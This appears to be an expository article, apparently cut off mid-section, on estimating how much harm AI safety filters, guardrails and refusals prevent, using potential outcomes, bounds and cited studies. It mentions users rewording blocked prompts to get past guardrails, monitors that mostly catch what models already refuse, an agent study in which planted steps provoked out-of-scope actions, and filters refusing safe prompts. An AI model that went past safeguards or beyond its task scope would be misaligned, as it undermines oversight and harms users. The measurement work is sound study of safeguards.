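# Estimating the effect of safety filters and refusals on harmful outputs when each prompt is logged under one condition

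## What a one-treatment log records and what it leaves out

Companies that deploy language models use safeguards, which are measures meant to reduce harmful outputs. An input filter checks the user's prompt and may block it before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. A safety prompt adds instructions to the model's input, and refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests on its own. Every safeguard has drawbacks, most obviously that it turns away some harmless requests, so the people who run one want to know how much harm it prevents.

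Whether a safeguard reduces harmful outputs is a causal question. The natural way to answer it is to compare what happened with the safeguard on to what would have happened with it off, but a deployed system's log usually records only one side of that comparison for each prompt. Developers' published tests often have a similar gap. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, surveyed the disclosures of leading developers and found that they rarely evaluated a model both with and without its mitigations. Both tests are needed because a model that refuses every dangerous request may or may not have dangerous capabilities behind the refusals.

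An invented log contains eight prompts. The safeguard is a filter that can block a prompt or pass it on with a cautionary instruction attached. The operator had the filter on for four prompts and off for the other four.

| Prompt | Z (filter on?) | D (refused or blocked?) | Y (harmful output?) | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 1 |
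| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |

Z is the logged condition, D is whether the user met a refusal or a block, and Y is whether the output was harmful. Z and D need separate columns because the model can refuse even when the filter is off, as it did on prompt 7. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the refusals that came from one text guard separately from those that came from the model. The guard produced none of the refusals, somewhat under half, or nearly all, depending on what the test let it read. They point out that even this share only describes where a system's refusals come from and does not measure the harm prevented.

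The last two columns hold the potential outcomes. Y(0) is whether the output would be harmful with the filter off, and Y(1) is whether it would be harmful with the filter on. Every prompt has both, but the log records only the one that matches its condition. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and uses Donald Rubin's term "Science Table" for the two columns with every cell filled in. Here eight of the sixteen cells are missing. Logging more prompts would not fill them in, since a ninth prompt would add one known cell and one missing cell.

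The two columns make sense only if "on" and "off" each mean one thing, which the textbook calls consistency. If a vendor changed the filter's threshold halfway through the log, "on" covers two different treatments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an organisation would do without a predictive model, such as applying manual rules. "Off" needs a similar description for a filter, because it might mean the model with no filter or with last year's keyword list.

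### Four strata and one average

The pair Y(0), Y(1) can take four values, so there are four kinds of prompt.

| Stratum | Y(0) | Y(1) | What the safeguard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 1 | 0 | turns a harmful output into a harmless one |
| Induced | 0 | 1 | turns a harmless output into a harmful one |
| Always harmful | 1 | 1 | does not stop the harm |
| Never harmful | 0 | 0 | has no harm to stop |

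These groups are called latent strata because the log never shows which one a prompt belongs to. The idea comes from medicine. Magnusson, Schmidli and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect*, sorted patients in a multiple sclerosis trial by whether they would relapse with the drug and whether they would relapse without it. Their benefiters, harmed, doomed and immune correspond, in order, to the four rows above. Statisticians call such groups principal strata when they are defined by a variable that the treatment affects, such as relapse in that trial or harmful output here. A prompt's stratum is a fixed property, like its length, so the treatment does not change it, though nobody can observe it. No published study appears to have applied the idea to a safety filter's log from start to finish.

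Each logged row narrows the prompt's stratum to two possibilities. Prompt 5 produced a harmful output with the filter off, so its stratum is either "prevented" or "always harmful". Prompt 2 produced a harmless output with the filter on, so its stratum is either "prevented" or "never harmful".

Now consider the average effect, the mean of Y(1) minus Y(0). The harm rate with the safeguard on is the induced share plus the always harmful share. With the safeguard off it is the prevented share plus the always harmful share. Subtract, and the always harmful prompts cancel:

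average effect = induced share − prevented share.

A single number therefore represents two. Here are two ways to fill in the missing cells, both consistent with the log.

| Prompt | Completion A | Completion B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prevented | prevented |
| 2 | never harmful | never harmful |
| 3 | always harmful | induced |
| 4 | never harmful | prevented |
| 5 | always harmful | prevented |
| 6 | prevented | prevented |
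| 7 | never harmful | never harmful |
| 8 | never harmful | induced |

In both completions, four of the eight prompts would be harmful with the filter off and two with it on, so the average effect is minus 25 percentage points. The filter prevents two harms and causes none in A, but prevents four and causes two in B. An operator would surely feel differently about these two filters, but could not tell from the log which one they had.

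The same thing happens when the average is zero. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a website test in which half of users click whichever version they see. Perhaps the change affected nobody. Or perhaps it won over every user who would not have clicked and lost every user who would have. (Kallus codes 1 as the good outcome, so his signs run opposite to the ones here.)

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran every task with and without their safeguard, which gives a rough count of all four groups. They gave a coding agent 100 software tasks, each with a planted step designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agent attempted each task three times with a set of guardrail instructions and three times without. Reviewers found abnormal behaviour, such as actions outside the task's scope, only without the guardrail on 41 tasks, under both conditions on 33, only with the guardrail on 3,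 and under neither on 23. The average effect on tasks is thus 3 minus 41, or minus 38 points, which includes the small induced group of 3 tasks. These groups only approximate the strata. Each label pools three random runs, so fresh runs could move a task from one group to another, and the reviewers could see which condition they were judging.

### Three questions about one filter

People who ask whether a filter works may be asking any of three things.

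The average effect of the filter is how much it changes the harm rate. Calculating it requires only the harm rate with the filter on and the harm rate with it off.

An analyst may want to know what share of would-be harms the filter prevents, where would-be harms are the outputs that are harmful with the filter off. This is the prevented share divided by the sum of the prevented and always harmful shares. The denominator is the harm rate with the filter off. The numerator depends on the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1) across prompts.

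Or they may ask whether a particular output that was harmless with the filter on would have been harmful with it off. Answering this also requires the joint distribution of outcomes with and without the filter. Even then, the answer for a single prompt is a probability, equal to the proportion of prompts with harmless output under the filter that would have produced harmful output without it.

| Question | Quantity | Completion A | Completion B |
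|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the harm rate | induced − prevented | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Share of would-be harms prevented | prevented ÷ (prevented + always harmful) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance that a harmless output would have been harmful | prevented ÷ (prevented + never harmful) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the two joint questions their standard names. If "exposure" means having the filter off, the probability of necessity is the chance that a harm which occurred without the filter would not have occurred with it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a harmless output under the filter would have been harmful without it. Epidemiologists and courts ask the necessity question to find out whether an exposure caused a particular illness. Frequencies alone do not determine either probability, even when nothing confounds the comparison.

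The obstacle is identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the logged kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. *Bridging multiple worlds* (2024) explains that, in general, data of this kind identify the distribution of each potential outcome separately but not their joint distribution. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes an average effect, which compares two means, from the fraction of individuals made worse off, which depends on both outcomes for the same individual. Unlimited data confine such a fraction to a range. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a point only in degenerate cases, where the recorded features fully determine the outcome under at least one of the conditions.

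A baseline run of the same task doesn't show what would have happened in the guarded run without the guardrail, because the model samples its actions at random in each run. Comparing the two therefore can't establish whether the guardrail changed a particular output. Dai and Wang's reviewers made this kind of comparison when they attributed a safety gain to the guardrail in 129 of 300 runs and a safety loss in 7.

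### When the two harm rates are comparable

In the invented log, the harm rate was 1 in 4 with the filter on and 2 in 4 with it off. Whether this difference is evidence of even an average effect depends on how the operator decided which prompts got the filter.

Random assignment is the best case. If the operator flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether the filter is on, the two groups of prompts differ only by chance, and the difference in their harm rates estimates the average effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows why assignment matters with a simulation of 500 patients, in which the treatment lowers a beneficial outcome by about 0.5 on average. A doctor who assigns the treatment by coin flip sees a difference of −0.55, while one who knows how each patient will respond, and treats only those it will not hurt, sees +2.17. The joint distribution remains unknown even with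 randomisation, because a perfectly randomised log of any size would be consistent with both completions A and B.

Confounding occurs when whatever determines a prompt's condition is also related to the outcome. Suppose a quick first screen sends suspicious prompts through the filter and lets the rest skip it. The filtered prompts are then already riskier, so a filter that works well can show a higher harm rate than no filter. The textbook's example is a study of kidney stones in which open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of cases and a small puncture in 83 percent. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93 percent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69). It looked worse overall because doctors had used it on 77 percent of the patients with large stones and only 24 percent of those with small ones. Comparing filtered and unfiltered prompts with the same recorded features removes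 the bias if, among such prompts, the condition is unrelated to the potential outcomes. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. There is little reason to believe it if the screen used something the log did not keep, such as the user's history.

Comparing like with like also requires overlap, which means that every kind of prompt had some chance of each condition. If the screen sends every question about explosives through the filter, the log contains no explosives questions with the filter off. Any estimate of what the filter prevents for explosives questions is then an extrapolation from other topics, however many rows the log has.

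Interference is a separate problem that occurs when the condition of one prompt affects the outcome of another. Filters make it likely because people respond to being blocked. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that forbidden outputs often get past guardrails after a user deliberately rephrases a prompt. If the filter blocks a user's first prompt and the user then sends a reworded one, the second prompt exists only because the filter was on for the first. The second prompt has no well-defined Y(0) and Y(1), because its outcome depends on the filter's setting for both prompts.

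Monotonicity is the assumption that the safeguard never turns a harmless output into a harmful one, so that the induced stratum is empty. Under this assumption, the prevented share equals the fall in the harm rate, and the stratum of some prompts can be identified. Prompt 3, harmful with the filter on, must be always harmful, and prompts 7 and 8 must be never harmful. The assumption probably holds for filters in most cases, but a stock refusal sent to somebody describing a medical emergency could count as a harmful output where a plain answer would not. Dai and Wang's three tasks also give reason to doubt it for safeguards that work through instructions. The log allows only a partial test. Magnusson and colleagues explain that, under randomisation, a higher harm rate in the treated group than in the untreated group rules monotonicity out, but a lower one does not establish it. Completion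 B, for example, has a lower harm rate with the filter on but still includes two induced harms.

### Blocked against unblocked

Many people will first try a quicker comparison between blocked or refused prompts and answered ones, which sorts the log by D instead of Z. In the invented log, none of the three refused prompts (1, 4 and 7) led to a harmful output, while three of the five answered ones did. The gap is 60 percentage points, compared with 25 when the log is sorted by condition.

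The 60 points mean very little. A block replaces the answer with a stock message, so the zero among blocked prompts is almost true by definition. The filter also chose those prompts because they looked dangerous, so the comparison is confounded. Prompt 7 is in the refused group although the filter never acted on it. More generally, D is a consequence of the treatment. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review that treats the subject as a missing-data problem, cites work going back to 1957 showing that adjusting for such a variable as if it were a background feature generally biases the estimated effect.

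Counting blocks as prevented harms is no better, because the model might have refused by itself. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a model with no external filter refused 193 of 720 harmful prompts. Filters also seem more likely to flag the prompts that a model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sampled a model's responses to 647 harmful requests and checked which requests seven safety monitors would flag. When set to flag 1 percent of benign prompts, each monitor flagged requests that the model refuses at 1.1 to 6.4 times the rate of requests that it answers. Blocking a request that the model would have refused prevents no harm, so a filter can identify harmful prompts accurately and still have a small effect. Liu and colleagues find the same gap between prediction and effect across automated decision systems in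 medicine, education and the courts.

### Prompt, conversation or user

We have chosen to treat the prompt as the unit so far. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns against treating outcomes from the same person at two different times as both potential outcomes of one unit. Its example is a man who had a headache yesterday without aspirin and has none today with aspirin. The man yesterday and the man today are two units with four potential outcomes between them, only two of which were observed. Likewise, a user who sends identical text on Monday with the filter off and on Tuesday with it on provides one outcome for each of two units, unless we assume that nothing relevant changed overnight.

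The choice of unit can change the estimated effect. In Dai and Wang's data, the guardrail lowers the share of abnormal runs from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, a drop of 42.3 points, compared with the 38 points above when counting by task. With a filter, the choice of unit can even change the stratum. Suppose somebody makes a dangerous request, is blocked, rewords it and gets the answer, but the original request would have worked with the filter off. The original prompt is then in the prevented stratum, while the conversation is always harmful if Y records whether any of its outputs was harmful.

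If the filter stays on or off throughout a conversation, treating the conversation as the unit removes that source of interference, because the rewording then happens within one unit. If users carry what they learned into a later chat, the interference returns and the user is the better unit. Larger units shrink the sample and make the outcome coarser. A log of a million prompts may come from a few thousand people, and if Y records only whether any harm occurred, a filter that stops nine of a user's ten harmful outputs leaves that user in the always harmful stratum.

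## A filter switched on at random: average effects and bounds on prevented harm

Suppose an operator flips a coin for every prompt to decide whether a filter is on, and users don't change their behaviour in response. These conditions rule out confounding and interference, so a large log gives good estimates of the harm rates with the filter off and on. How much we can learn about the strata from these two rates depends on how strong the filter is.

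*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* is a useful test case because its data cover every prompt both with and without the filter. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a judgement the developer specifies, in this case whether a prompt is harmful. The researchers placed it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and blocked any prompt that scored 0.5 or more. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful: 520 from AdvBench, an adversarial-attack benchmark, and 200 from the unsafe part of XSTest, which pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that contain similar words. The model answered 527 of the 720 without the filter (73.2 percent) and 17 with it (2.4 percent). On 250 safe XSTest prompts, the filter raised refusals from 3 to 27.

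These figures use "answered" as a proxy for "harmful". The study counted a prompt as answered if the response reached the user without a Jev block and contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. When a coauthor read 40 randomly chosen answers from the ungated run, 34 (85 percent) were harmful. At that rate, about 448 of the 527 answers were harmful, or 62 percent of the 720 prompts instead of 73 percent. With only 40 answers sampled, the 85 percent could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. Nobody reports how many of the 17 remaining answers were harmful, so Y equals 1 here whenever the user received an answer.

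The study becomes an ordinary log if a coin flip decides, for each prompt, which condition's result is kept and which is hidden. This leaves about 360 gated results, of which 8 or 9 are answers, and about 360 ungated results, of which about 264 are answers. The analyst can still estimate the answer rate under each condition but never sees both outcomes for the same prompt.

### Bounds on the prevented share

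Write p0 for the harm rate with the filter off and p1 for the harm rate with it on. The prevented and always harmful shares add up to p0, the induced and always harmful shares add up to p1, and all four shares add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns. If the prevented share is *a*, the others follow:

| Stratum | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Prevented | a |
| Always harmful | p0 − a |
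| Induced | a − (p0 − p1) |
| Never harmful | 1 − p1 − a |

No share can be negative. The second row therefore requires *a* to be at most p0, the third requires it to be at least p0 − p1, and the fourth requires it to be at most 1 − p1. Together these give

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ prevented share ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

Every value in this range yields four valid shares, so the two rates alone cannot narrow the range further. Statisticians call the ends of the range the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, credit Gadbury and colleagues with deriving them for randomised trials in 2004. Kallus gives the same expression for the fraction of people a treatment hurts, who correspond to the prevented prompts here because his coding is reversed.

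Compare the Jev gate with an invented weak filter that lowers the harm rate from 30 to 25 percent:

| | Jev gate, lower end | Jev gate, upper end | Weak filter, lower end | Weak filter, upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 70.8% | 73.2% | 5% | 30% |
| Induced | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 25% |
| Always harmful | 2.4% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Never harmful | 26.8% | 24.4% | 70% | 45% |

The Jev range is narrow because so few answers get past the gate. In general, a formula in Liang and Wu's paper implies that the width of the range is the smallest of p0, p1, 1 − p0 and 1 − p1. When a filter leaves little harm, the width equals the rate of harm that remains.

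The bounds on prevented harm can be close together in absolute terms but far apart relative to the effect. Suppose harmful outputs are rare, as they presumably are in ordinary traffic, and a filter lowers the rate from 10 in 10,000 prompts to 8. The share of prompts on which the filter prevents harm then lies between 2 and 10 in 10,000. That range is less than a tenth of a percentage point wide, but its upper end is five times its lower end.

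For Jev, we can check the bounds against the true counts. The researchers stored one ungated response per prompt and reconstructed all their configurations from those responses, so both outcomes are known for every prompt. There were 510 prevented prompts, 17 always answered, 193 never answered and none induced. The true prevented share is 510/720, or 70.8 percent, which equals the lower bound. This is little evidence about monotonicity, because the gate in the reconstruction could only remove a stored answer, which made induced prompts impossible.

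The gate blocked 698 of the harmful prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of those on its own, so a count of blocks would overstate the number of prevented answers by 37 percent.

### Why monotonicity matters most for weak filters

Under monotonicity, the induced share is zero, so the prevented share equals the lower end of its range. For Jev, whose prevented share is above 70 percent, this assumption narrows a 2.4-point range to a single value. For the weak filter, it narrows a range of 5 to 30 percent to 5 percent.

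An analyst who wrongly assumes monotonicity will understate how much harm the filter prevents and miss all the harm it causes. The share of prompts where the filter prevents harm minus the share where it causes harm must equal p0 − p1, so each prompt by which the first share exceeds its lower bound is matched by one where the filter causes harm.

The upper end is implausible for most filters. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true value reaches it only if the always harmful stratum or the never harmful stratum is empty. For the weak filter, this would mean that the filter caused every harmful output that occurred while it was on.

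Wu and colleagues propose assuming only that Y(0) and Y(1) are not negatively correlated, which is weaker than monotonicity. In medicine, a patient's general health affects the outcome with or without a drug, so the two outcomes tend to agree. The same is probably true of prompts, since a request for bomb-making instructions is more likely than a request for a recipe to get a harmful output, with or without the filter. The assumption lowers the upper bound to p0(1 − p1), or 22.5 percent for the weak filter.

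If ρ is the correlation between Y(0) and Y(1), then

prevented share = p0(1 − p1) − ρ√[p0(1 − p0)p1(1 − p1)].

An analyst can try several values of ρ and see how much the conclusion changes. For the weak filter:

| Correlation ρ | Prevented | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| −0.38 (lowest possible) | 30% | 25% |
| 0 | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.88 (highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

Monotonicity corresponds to the last row, so assuming it for this filter means assuming a correlation of 0.88. Wu and colleagues point out that an upper limit on the correlation can also show that a filter causes harm on some prompts. If there were good reason to think that ρ is at most 0.5, at least 7.6 percent of prompts would be induced, even though the filter lowers the harm rate on average.

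Another option is to allow for a little induced harm. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes a relaxation by Mueller and Pearl called ε-limited harm. If the induced share is at most ε, the prevented share is at most p0 − p1 + ε. With ε at 1 percent, the weak filter prevents between 5 and 6 percent. The 1 percent is hard to justify because it can't be derived from the log.

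### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl's two probabilities divide the prevented share by different denominators. When a coin flip decides the condition,

probability of necessity = prevented share ÷ p0,

probability of sufficiency = prevented share ÷ (1 − p1).

The probability of necessity is the chance that an output that was harmful with the filter off would have been harmless with it on. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an output that was harmless with the filter on would have been harmful with it off. Dividing the bounds on the prevented share by the share of filter-off outputs that were harmful gives bounds on the probability of necessity. Dividing them by the share of filter-on outputs that were harmless gives bounds on the probability of sufficiency.

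| | Jev gate | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 96.8% to 100% | 16.7% to 100% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 72.5% to 75.0% | 6.7% to 40% |

The lower bound on necessity equals 1 − p1/p0, the relative reduction in the harm rate. The Jev study reports a relative reduction of 96.8 percent. Tian and Pearl show that interpreting this figure as the share of would-be answers the gate stops requires two assumptions, no confounding and monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the figure is only a minimum for that share. They argue that epidemiologists often call the equivalent figure an "attributable fraction" without stating either assumption.

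They also discuss how judges have often held a defendant responsible for an illness when exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. The equivalent test for a filter is whether the harm rate is more than twice as high with the filter off. The ratio of the two rates is 31 for the Jev gate and 1.2 for the weak filter. If someone sued over a harmful output and argued that the weak filter would have stopped it, the two harm rates would not be enough to decide the claim, because the probability that this is true could be anywhere from 17 to 100 percent.

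### Subgroups can reveal induced harm

Overall rates can hide groups of prompts that the safeguard affects in opposite ways. Suppose the safeguard is a cautionary instruction and the log contains two equally large groups. In group A, dangerous technical requests, the instruction lowers the harm rate from 50 to 10 percent. In group B, messages from people in distress, it raises the rate from 10 to 40 percent because the cautious replies discourage people from getting help. Across both groups, these invented rates average 30 percent without the instruction and 25 percent with it, the same as for the weak filter.

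| | p0 | p1 | Prevented | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40–50% | 0–10% |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0–10% | 30–40% |
| All prompts, from the groups | 0.30 | 0.25 | 20–30% | 15–25% |
| All prompts, from overall rates only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5–30% | 0–25% |

At least 15 percent of all prompts are induced, so monotonicity is false. The overall rates gave no hint of this.

*The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that finding no such group doesn't establish monotonicity. Group A's harm rate fell by 40 percentage points, but the filter could still have induced harm on up to a tenth of the group's prompts.

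Liang and Wu prove that dividing the prompts more finely never widens the bounds, and that four groups are enough to make the bounds as tight as the recorded features allow. The grouping uses four estimated probabilities for each prompt: that the output is harmful with the filter off, harmless with it off, harmful with it on, and harmless with it on. Each prompt's group depends on which of the four is largest.

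The Jev data illustrate this last point. The prevented share is between 66.7 and 67.1 percent on AdvBench and between 81.5 and 89.0 percent on the unsafe XSTest prompts. Averaging these ranges, weighted by the size of each set, gives 70.8 to 73.2 percent, the same as before. In both sets, the probability of no answer with the gate on is the largest of the four.

In small groups, chance differences can look like induced harm. Suppose a filter does nothing, so the harm rate is 25 percent under both conditions, and the log is split into groups with 50 filtered and 50 unfiltered prompts each. In about half the groups, the filtered prompts will do worse by chance. Adding up these apparent increases suggests that the filter induces harm on at least 3.5 percent of prompts, when the true minimum is zero. Liang and Wu prove that the estimated range is, on average, at least as narrow as the true one.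 They form their groups using either separate data or a part of the log that they don't use to estimate the rates. This prevents an analyst from choosing groups because their results look striking, but very small groups remain noisy.

Tian and Pearl show that combining a randomised experiment with ordinary records can sometimes reveal induced harm, even when the operator doesn't know which groups to look for. Suppose the operator randomises part of the traffic and finds the weak filter's rates of 30 and 25 percent. In the rest of the traffic, staff or software choose when to use the filter. They happen to turn it on for group A and off for group B, and the harm rate in that traffic is 10 percent.

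Under monotonicity this can't happen. If the safeguard never causes harm, any mixture of "on" and "off" must have a harm rate between the always-on rate of 25 percent and the always-off rate of 30 percent. Moving from "always off" to the ordinary practice lowers the harm rate by 20 points, and the only change is that some prompts now get the safeguard, so it must prevent harm on at least 20 percent of prompts. Because keeping it always on lowers the rate by only 5 points, it must also cause harm on at least 15 percent. The group table gave the same result, but this calculation doesn't need any record of the groups. Tian and Pearl add that a failed test could also mean that the experiment and the ordinary records cover different populations.

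### How many prompts the comparison needs

All these ranges treat p0 and p1 as known, whereas a real log only estimates them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language model tests. With n0 prompts in the off group and n1 in the on group, the standard error of the difference is

√[p0(1 − p0)/n0 + p1(1 − p1)/n1].

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. In the Jev log with one condition hidden, each group has 360 prompts and the standard error is 2.5 points, so the interval for the average effect runs from about 66 to 76 points. Sampling error therefore contributes more uncertainty than the missing joint distribution, which accounts for only 2.4 points. For the weak filter, the missing joint distribution contributes more. The standard error is 2 points with 1,000 prompts in each group, but the bounds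 on the prevented share are 25 points apart, and more data will not narrow them.

An operator needs about 1,250 prompts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the weak filter's effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Rare harms require far more prompts, about 350,000 in each group if the filter lowers the harm rate from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000.

These figures assume that prompts are independent. But one user may send dozens of similar requests, and if these all succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than a single request. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. A log with many prompts per user needs the same correction, with prompts grouped by user as DROP's questions are grouped by passage.

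Running every prompt under both conditions usually gives a more precise estimate, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. The gain depends on the strata. For 1,000 prompts and the weak filter, a coin-flip log has a standard error of 2.8 points. Running all 1,000 both ways would reduce it to 0.7 points if monotonicity holds, but only to 2.3 if the prevented share is at its upper end. Sampling several answers to each prompt can reduce the error further. On a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percent for a paired comparison and 1 to 2 percent after averaging the answers.

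### Leaving dangerous requests unfiltered

Assigning the filter by coin flip means deliberately switching it off for some requests it would have blocked. In the rare-harm example, the 350,000 unfiltered prompts would produce about 70 more harmful outputs than they would have with the filter on. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. An operator might tolerate 70 extra insults to learn whether a filter works, but not 70 extra sets of instructions for making a nerve agent.

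Making the groups unequal reduces the number of extra harmful outputs. If nearly all traffic keeps the filter, the sampling error of the filter-on group is negligible. The filter-off group then needs about 196,000 prompts, which produce about 40 extra harmful outputs.

For the most dangerous topics, the operator will probably refuse to switch the filter off. This is surely right, but it leaves p0 unknown for the prompts where prevention matters most. Suppose these topics make up 2 percent of traffic and nothing harmful gets past the filter there. Without data from the off condition, the share of all traffic where the filter prevents harm on these topics could be anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The measured effect on the remaining traffic is 0.02 percentage points, so the unmeasured effect could be a hundred times as large.

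The operator could instead compare two working safeguards, such as the current filter and a stricter one. Nobody goes unprotected, but the result measures only the difference between the two filters, not how much harm either prevents compared with no filter. Benchmark tests like the Jev study also leave nobody unprotected, because no member of the public receives the answers. However, benchmark prompts may not resemble real traffic. AdvBench prompts had an average Jev score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts, and were much easier to catch.

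### A filter's effect depends on the other safeguards

Most deployed systems have more than one safeguard, and the effect of each depends on what the others already stop. The bounds show this because the prevented share can't exceed p0. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 73 percent of the harmful prompts, so the Jev gate had many harmful answers to prevent. If the model had answered only 5 percent, the same gate with the same accuracy could have prevented harmful answers to at most 5 percent of the prompts.

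The Jev study also tested a version with two layers. An input gate blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For scores in between, the model wrote a response and Jev checked it before the user saw it. Adding this check lowered the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720, or about one percentage point, and raised refusals of safe prompts from 4 to 10 out of 250. But the input gate had already blocked 661 of the harmful prompts, and the check examined only 36 responses to the rest. The one-point drop therefore can't be used to estimate what the check would do without this gate, when it could have examined all 527 answers.

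When a gate and an output check can each be on or off, every prompt has four potential outcomes, but the log still records only one. The effect of the output check must then be defined separately for when the gate is on and when it is off. An operator who wants to estimate both effects has to randomise both safeguards.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how easily an upstream layer's effect can be attributed to a downstream one. The study tested assistants for biology questions on 47 matched sets of benign and dual-use prompts. Dual-use prompts ask for information that could also serve a harmful purpose. A request first went to a commercial model, which could refuse it. If the model answered, a separate controller could warn, redact or refuse. Mahato measured selectivity, the percentage of dual-use prompts that the system acted on minus the percentage of benign ones. This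 outcome concerns D, the system's action, not whether an output was harmful.

| Model | Selectivity of the model alone | Change from a Gemini moderator | Change from word and format rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +55.3 points | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | +6.4 | +2.1 |

Opus refused all 47 dual-use prompts itself, so neither controller ever received one. Judged only by final actions, both systems built on Opus still looked highly selective, and both passed the study's main test. The moderator's −4.3 comes from two extra interventions on benign prompts. All its valid decisions on Opus answers were to allow them, so these two must have been malformed outputs, which the study counted against it. Gemini was not selective on its own, so the controllers could have improved selectivity there, but their gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

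The Opus result is a failure of overlap because no dual-use prompt reached the controllers. The data therefore can't show how the controllers would handle a dual-use prompt that Opus let through. A later version of Opus that refuses less might show whether the controllers are useful.

Mahato describes the breakdown as an accounting of observed actions, not a causal estimate. The comparison between the two models needs the same caution because the models wrote different answers and the word and format rules ran at different thresholds. Estimating the causal effect of the controllers without the provider's refusals would require running Opus with those refusals switched off, which an outside researcher generally cannot do.

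For an operator's own log, the definition of Z = 1 must therefore specify the filter's threshold, the model version, and every other active safeguard. If the provider updates the model halfway through the experiment, the coin flip still balances the two groups, but the estimate averages the filter's effects on two different systems.

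## Filters that only block and safeguards that change the answer

Assuming monotonicity narrowed the estimate of the weak filter's prevented share from a range of 5 to 30 percent to a single value, so an analyst needs some reason to believe the assumption. Some safeguards guarantee monotonicity by design, which an analyst can check without data. Other designs don't guarantee it, and a few experiments suggest that it can fail. Even when monotonicity holds, it covers only the immediate output, and users may change their behavior after a block in ways that still lead to the harm.

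### Replacing a finished draft

Take the simplest kind of output filter. The model writes a complete draft, the filter reads it, and the user receives either the draft or a fixed message such as "I can't help with that". Let B be 1 if the filter blocks the draft and 0 if it doesn't. With the filter off, the user would receive the draft, so Y(0) records whether the draft is harmful. With the filter on, the user receives a harmful output only if the draft is harmful and the filter misses it:

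Y(1) = Y(0) × (1 − B).

Y(1) can therefore never exceed Y(0), and the induced stratum is empty.

| Draft harmful? | Blocked? | Y(0) | Y(1) | Stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | Prevented |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | Always harmful |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | Never harmful |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | Never harmful |

Monotonicity holds however bad the filter is, even if it blocks drafts at random or blocks all of them. The downside of a bad filter appears in the third row, where the user loses a harmless answer.

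If the operator stores the blocked drafts, the log contains both Y(0) and Y(1), with no missing values. The operator doesn't need to randomly assign prompts or turn the filter off for a period. Someone can read the blocked drafts and count the harmful ones to get the number of prevented prompts. For prompts logged with the filter off, the operator can find Y(1) by running the same filter on the stored answers later.

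Some commercial systems already keep the drafts. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* documents a service that sits between a company's software and its language models. When a guardrail blocks a response, the service logs the model's raw text and marks the request with an error code. If it blocks a prompt instead, the model never runs, so there is no draft. The main log has no row for that prompt, and a separate usage record shows zero tokens.

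An input filter that only blocks is monotone for the same reason as the output filter, as long as the prompts it lets through reach the model unchanged. But its log lacks Y(0) for every prompt it blocked, and those are the only prompts where it could have prevented a harmful output. The guard model's log may still contain the text of those prompts, so they could be rerun later.

### What the argument assumes

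The model must produce the same draft whether the filter is on or off. A filter that only reads the text or the model's internal activations meets this condition. The condition fails if the developer tells the model that a filter will check its answers, or switches on a safety prompt along with the filter.

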